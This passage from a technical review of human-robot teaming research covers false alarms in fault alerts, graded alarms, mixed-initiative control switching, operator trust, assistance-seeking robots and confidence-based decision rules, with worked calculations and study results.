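The University of Massachusetts Lowell team that ran the hallway experiments advises designers to inform operators only when the robot is failing. This would avoid most of the effort of watching a display, and the team had found that people with its constant display had a higher workload.

The advice works less well when faults are rare. Suppose the robot is degraded 10 percent of the time, and a detector catches 90 percent of faults but also raises an alert in 10 percent of its checks on a healthy robot. Out of 1,000 checks, 100 find the robot degraded, which produces 90 true alerts. The other 900 produce 90 false ones. Half of all alerts are false, even though the detector is right in 90 percent of checks. With the same detector, the share depends heavily on how often the robot is degraded:

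| Time the robot is degraded | True alerts per 1,000 checks | False alerts per 1,000 checks | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

An alert can be worth acting on even if it is false half the time. In the junction example, the operator should take over when the robot's chance of turning the right way is below 85 percent. If a healthy robot is right 99 percent of the time and a degraded one 50 percent, the robot's chance of being right after a half-false alert is about 75 percent, so the operator should take over. If the robot is degraded only 1 percent of the time, that chance is still about 95 percent after an alert, so the operator should leave it alone. Taking over after an alert becomes worthwhile once the robot is degraded about 4 percent of the time. Below that rate, operators are right to ignore the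 alerts, and a louder alarm would only annoy them.

A better detector would make a larger share of alerts true. If the robot is degraded 10 percent of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent, without the detector missing more faults, for nine in ten alerts to be true. Designers can lower the rate more easily by raising the threshold for an alert, but then the detector misses more faults.

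### False alarms do more damage than misses

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is how operators respond when an alert sounds, and a compliant operator turns to the robot immediately. Reliance is how they behave while the alert is silent, and a reliant operator does other work without checking the robot. (Reliance here has a narrower meaning than leaving a robot in autonomous mode.) One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and misses to reduce only reliance.

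In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had a spoken alert that caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. Another had an alert that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The remaining groups had either a perfect alert or no alert.

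The alert's missed failures reduced people's reliance on it but not their compliance. When it sounded, they responded as quickly as they did to a perfect alert (0.37 against 0.41 seconds). But they followed the target less accurately, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

False alarms reduced both. People who received false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts, while people without any alert took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials. They also followed the target less accurately than people with perfect alerts, even in trials where the alert stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone. In this group, 44 percent of alerts were false, close to the half in the example above.

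The drone pilots showed a similar pattern. Those who heard mostly false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. Those whose alerts mostly missed failures looked within 4 seconds, but they spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no alerts. When busy, both groups caught far fewer failures than the pilots who had only the gauges. This suggests that a poor alert can be worse than none, although the groups were small and each pilot faced only about ten failures.

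Wickens and colleagues cite a threshold of about 70 percent reliability, below which this kind of automation stops being useful. But overall reliability is a poor guide when faults are rare. The detector in the example is right 90 percent of the time, yet if the robot is degraded 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of the detector's alerts are false.

### Graded alarms

An alarm can also show how likely a fault is. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) compared yes-or-no alarms with graded ones and found that graded alarms may lessen the "cry wolf" effect, in which people begin to reject an alarm after repeated false ones.

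The example shows why grading can help. Suppose 80 of the detector's 180 alerts are red and 100 are amber, and 70 of the red alerts and 20 of the amber ones are true. After a red alert, the robot has a 56 percent chance of turning the right way, so the operator should take over. After an amber alert, the chance is 89 percent. Leaving the robot alone loses 2.2 points on average and taking over loses 3, so the operator should only watch more closely. But operators have to know this, and one participant in the health bar pilot did not know what to do when the bar was amber.

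### How software decides to switch

In mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the software can change the mode at any time. Chiou and colleagues built a controller for this that works as follows:

1. A route planner uses a clean map, without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles, to calculate how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal.
2. The controller compares this ideal speed with the robot's actual speed. The difference is the error.
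3. It smooths the error by adding 6 percent of the latest value to 94 percent of the previous average.
4. When the average reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the controller changes to the other mode. It makes an exception if the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot.
5. An alarm sounds, a synthetic voice names the new mode and a notice appears on the screen. The average then resets, which prevents another automatic switch for a couple of seconds.

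The error can't exceed 0.1 metres per second. If the robot stops and the error stays at that maximum, the average reaches 0.07 after about 20 updates. The researchers replayed runs from their 2016 experiment and chose the threshold and amount of smoothing that best matched when operators had switched. The controller therefore reproduces those operators' timing, including any habit of switching late.

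The error is similar to the velocity error in robot health, so a designer could display it instead of using it to switch control automatically. It measures only how well the current driver is doing. The controller is designed on the assumption that the other driver would do better and is willing to take over, which may be false if the robot gets stuck while the operator is busy.

### From a simulator to a real building

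Chiou and colleagues first tested the controller in the simulated maze, with 16 people who had also taken part in their 2016 experiment. They then tested it on a real robot with 12 volunteers, who searched three areas of a university building for stuffed animals representing victims and marked what they found on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

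| | Time to finish (seconds) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Mode switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator** | | | |
| Only the operator switches | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Only the software switches | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Either can switch | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by software |
| **Real robot** | | | |
| Driving by hand only | 366.3 | 38.9 | – |
| Only the operator switches | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
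| Either can switch | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by software |

In the simulator, people were about 11 percent, or 44 seconds, faster with mixed-initiative control than when only they could switch. They also answered the shape cards faster and reported a lower workload. But the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The software made only 1.3 switches per run, which seems too few to save that much time directly. It may have helped by reassuring people, as one participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

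The real-robot experiment avoided this problem by varying the order of the conditions, and the advantage disappeared. Mixed-initiative runs were slower on average than runs in which only the operator could switch modes, though not significantly. Only operator-controlled switching was significantly faster than driving by hand.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The controller measured poor progress towards the original goal and switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back. The table supports this account, since operators made about 11.7 switches of their own per run with mixed-initiative control, compared with 9.1 without it. The extra 2.6 switches would be enough to undo most of the 3.4 that the software made.

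People also took longer in runs with more automatic switches (r = 0.68). The conflict may have slowed them down, but the controller may also have intervened more often for slower drivers. Several participants said they generally trusted the controller but sometimes found it intrusive.

The researchers suggest making the controller better at recognising what the operator is trying to do, and letting the operator and the software negotiate a switch before it happens. They also recommend telling operators why a switch is happening, which a confidence display could help with.

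### Trust in a robot that can take control

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), a companion experiment, measured how trust develops under mixed-initiative control. Twenty people each drove a simulated robot five times. Ten used mixed-initiative control, and for the other ten only the operator could switch control modes. After each run, participants rated from 1 to 5 their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other.

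| | Mixed-initiative, first to fifth run | Operator only, first to fifth run |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.6 to 4.9 | 4.35 to 4.55 |
| Trust in themselves | 3.75 to 4.5 | 4.15 to 4.7 |
| Shared understanding | 4.15 to 4.8 | 4.25 to 4.7 |

All three increases were significant only with mixed-initiative control. This is weak evidence that mixed-initiative control builds trust faster, because the increases were similar in the two groups. Trust in the robot rose by 0.3 points in one group and 0.2 in the other, and it was already near the top of the scale. Average ratings also did not differ significantly between the groups.

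People who reported better shared understanding with the mixed-initiative robot made fewer switches of their own (ρ = −0.66) and finished sooner (ρ = −0.72). These correlations come from only ten people, and doing well may have made people feel that they understood the robot. But they fit the idea that operators who know why the software switches will override it less often. Everyone had received at least 20 minutes of training, including a basic explanation of the controller.

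### Robots that ask for help

A robot can stop and ask the operator to take over instead of switching modes. It waits for the operator, so a slow response delays the task, but the robot doesn't make its situation worse by driving on.

*Trust-Aware Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked the supervisor to steer its arm. Supervisors could also interrupt an attempt they expected to fail. The robot succeeded 97 percent of the time when its path was clear and 75 percent when an obstacle was in the way. The team earned 3 points for a successful attempt, 1 when the robot asked for help and none when the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 for a failure.

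The researchers used the choices of 33 people to build a model in which a supervisor's trust is either high or low. On obstructed objects, supervisors let the robot try 94 percent of the time when trust was high and 43 percent when it was low. In this model, the robot's best policy was to ask for help only when an object was obstructed and the probability that trust was high was about 0.73 or lower.

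A short calculation gives the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at an obstructed object earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points on average, and asking for help earns 1. Trying is therefore better only if the supervisor lets the robot go ahead at least 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a probability of high trust of about 0.73. The calculation ignores later objects and still gives the same threshold, so any lasting effect of the request on trust seems to have had little influence on the policy.

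In a test with 18 other people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked for help. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a supervisor who steered the arm earned the team a point if the robot had asked for help but nothing after an interruption, although the work was the same. In the model, asking for help with an obstructed object may also restore low trust, but the estimated chance is only 13 percent, with a standard error of 17 percentage points.

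This robot asks for help when it predicts that the supervisor will interrupt, even though its chance of success hasn't changed. A robot with a live confidence estimate could ask when that estimate is low. If the supervisor never interrupted, asking would give a higher expected score under the same scoring whenever the robot's chance of success was below 5 in 7, or about 71 percent.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, added a second task, in which supervisors had to keep a cursor on a moving ball. Their policy also accounted for the supervisor's performance on this task. With the policy, the median score was 65.75 and supervisors interrupted 16 times in total, compared with 57 and 23 with a robot that never asked for help. Only five people took part in this test. The researchers point out that a supervisor can finish tracking the ball before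 helping, because the robot has stopped. Supervisors couldn't do this with an alert that leaves the robot moving.

### Letting the more confident one decide

Another approach is to follow the robot or the operator, whichever is more confident. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, tested this rule on a judgement about robots, not on the choice of a control mode. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 80. In each of 100 trials, a person drove two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which one responded to the controls with less delay. An AI adviser, set to be right 70 percent of the time, also gave an answer. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 1 to 4, and the person could then revise their answer.

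When the person and the adviser disagreed, the rule was right more often than the person's final answer (64.3 versus 60.2 percent with a well-calibrated adviser). Nguyen and colleagues also report that the rule was right 75.0 percent of the time with a well-calibrated adviser and 70.5 percent with a poorly calibrated one. They don't explain why the 75.0 percent differs from the 64.3 percent, but the two figures may cover different sets of trials.

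They call the adviser "well-calibrated" because it tended to be more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Calibration also affected how people revised their own answers. With the well-calibrated adviser, people changed wrong answers to right ones about four times as often as right ones to wrong, whereas the two kinds of change were almost equally common with the poorly calibrated adviser.

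The rule also needs calibration in the stricter sense, in which confidence matches how often an answer is right. For example, suppose an operator feels sure half the time and is then right 90 percent of the time, but is right only 60 percent of the time when unsure. The operator's overall accuracy is 75 percent. The robot is always right 70 percent of the time:

| Confidence the robot reports | Whose answer the rule follows | Accuracy |
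|---|---|---|
| 70% | The operator's when sure, the robot's otherwise | 80% |
| 95% | Always the robot's | 70% |

An overconfident robot makes the team perform worse than the operator alone. Using the rule to choose a control mode would cause the same problem, because an overconfident robot would keep control when it should give it up. The operator would also have to keep reporting confidence while driving, which neither an alert nor a display requires.

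### When each option fits

A constant display is most useful to an operator with one robot and little else to do, especially if the robot's confidence changes gradually. It also suits a robot whose detector is too inaccurate for alerts, because the operator can compare a falling value with the camera feed before acting.

Alerts suit busy operators if faults are common enough, or the detector accurate enough, for most alerts to be worth obeying. A slow response is less dangerous when the robot can stop safely, request help and wait, as a wheeled robot in a corridor usually can but a car on a motorway can't.

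Automatic switching makes most sense when the operator can't act, for example because the connection has failed. In that case the software can only switch towards autonomy. When the operator can act, automatic switching works best if the current goal is available to the software, so it suits a drive between fixed waypoints better than a search in which the operator may stop to look at something.

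Designers can also combine the options, as Hopkins did with a live display that beeped shortly before a failure. To compare the options for robots, researchers could give the same operators the same confidence signal as a display, as an alert and as a trigger for automatic switching. Some drops in the signal would have to be false alarms, because a signal that is always right would favour automatic switching.
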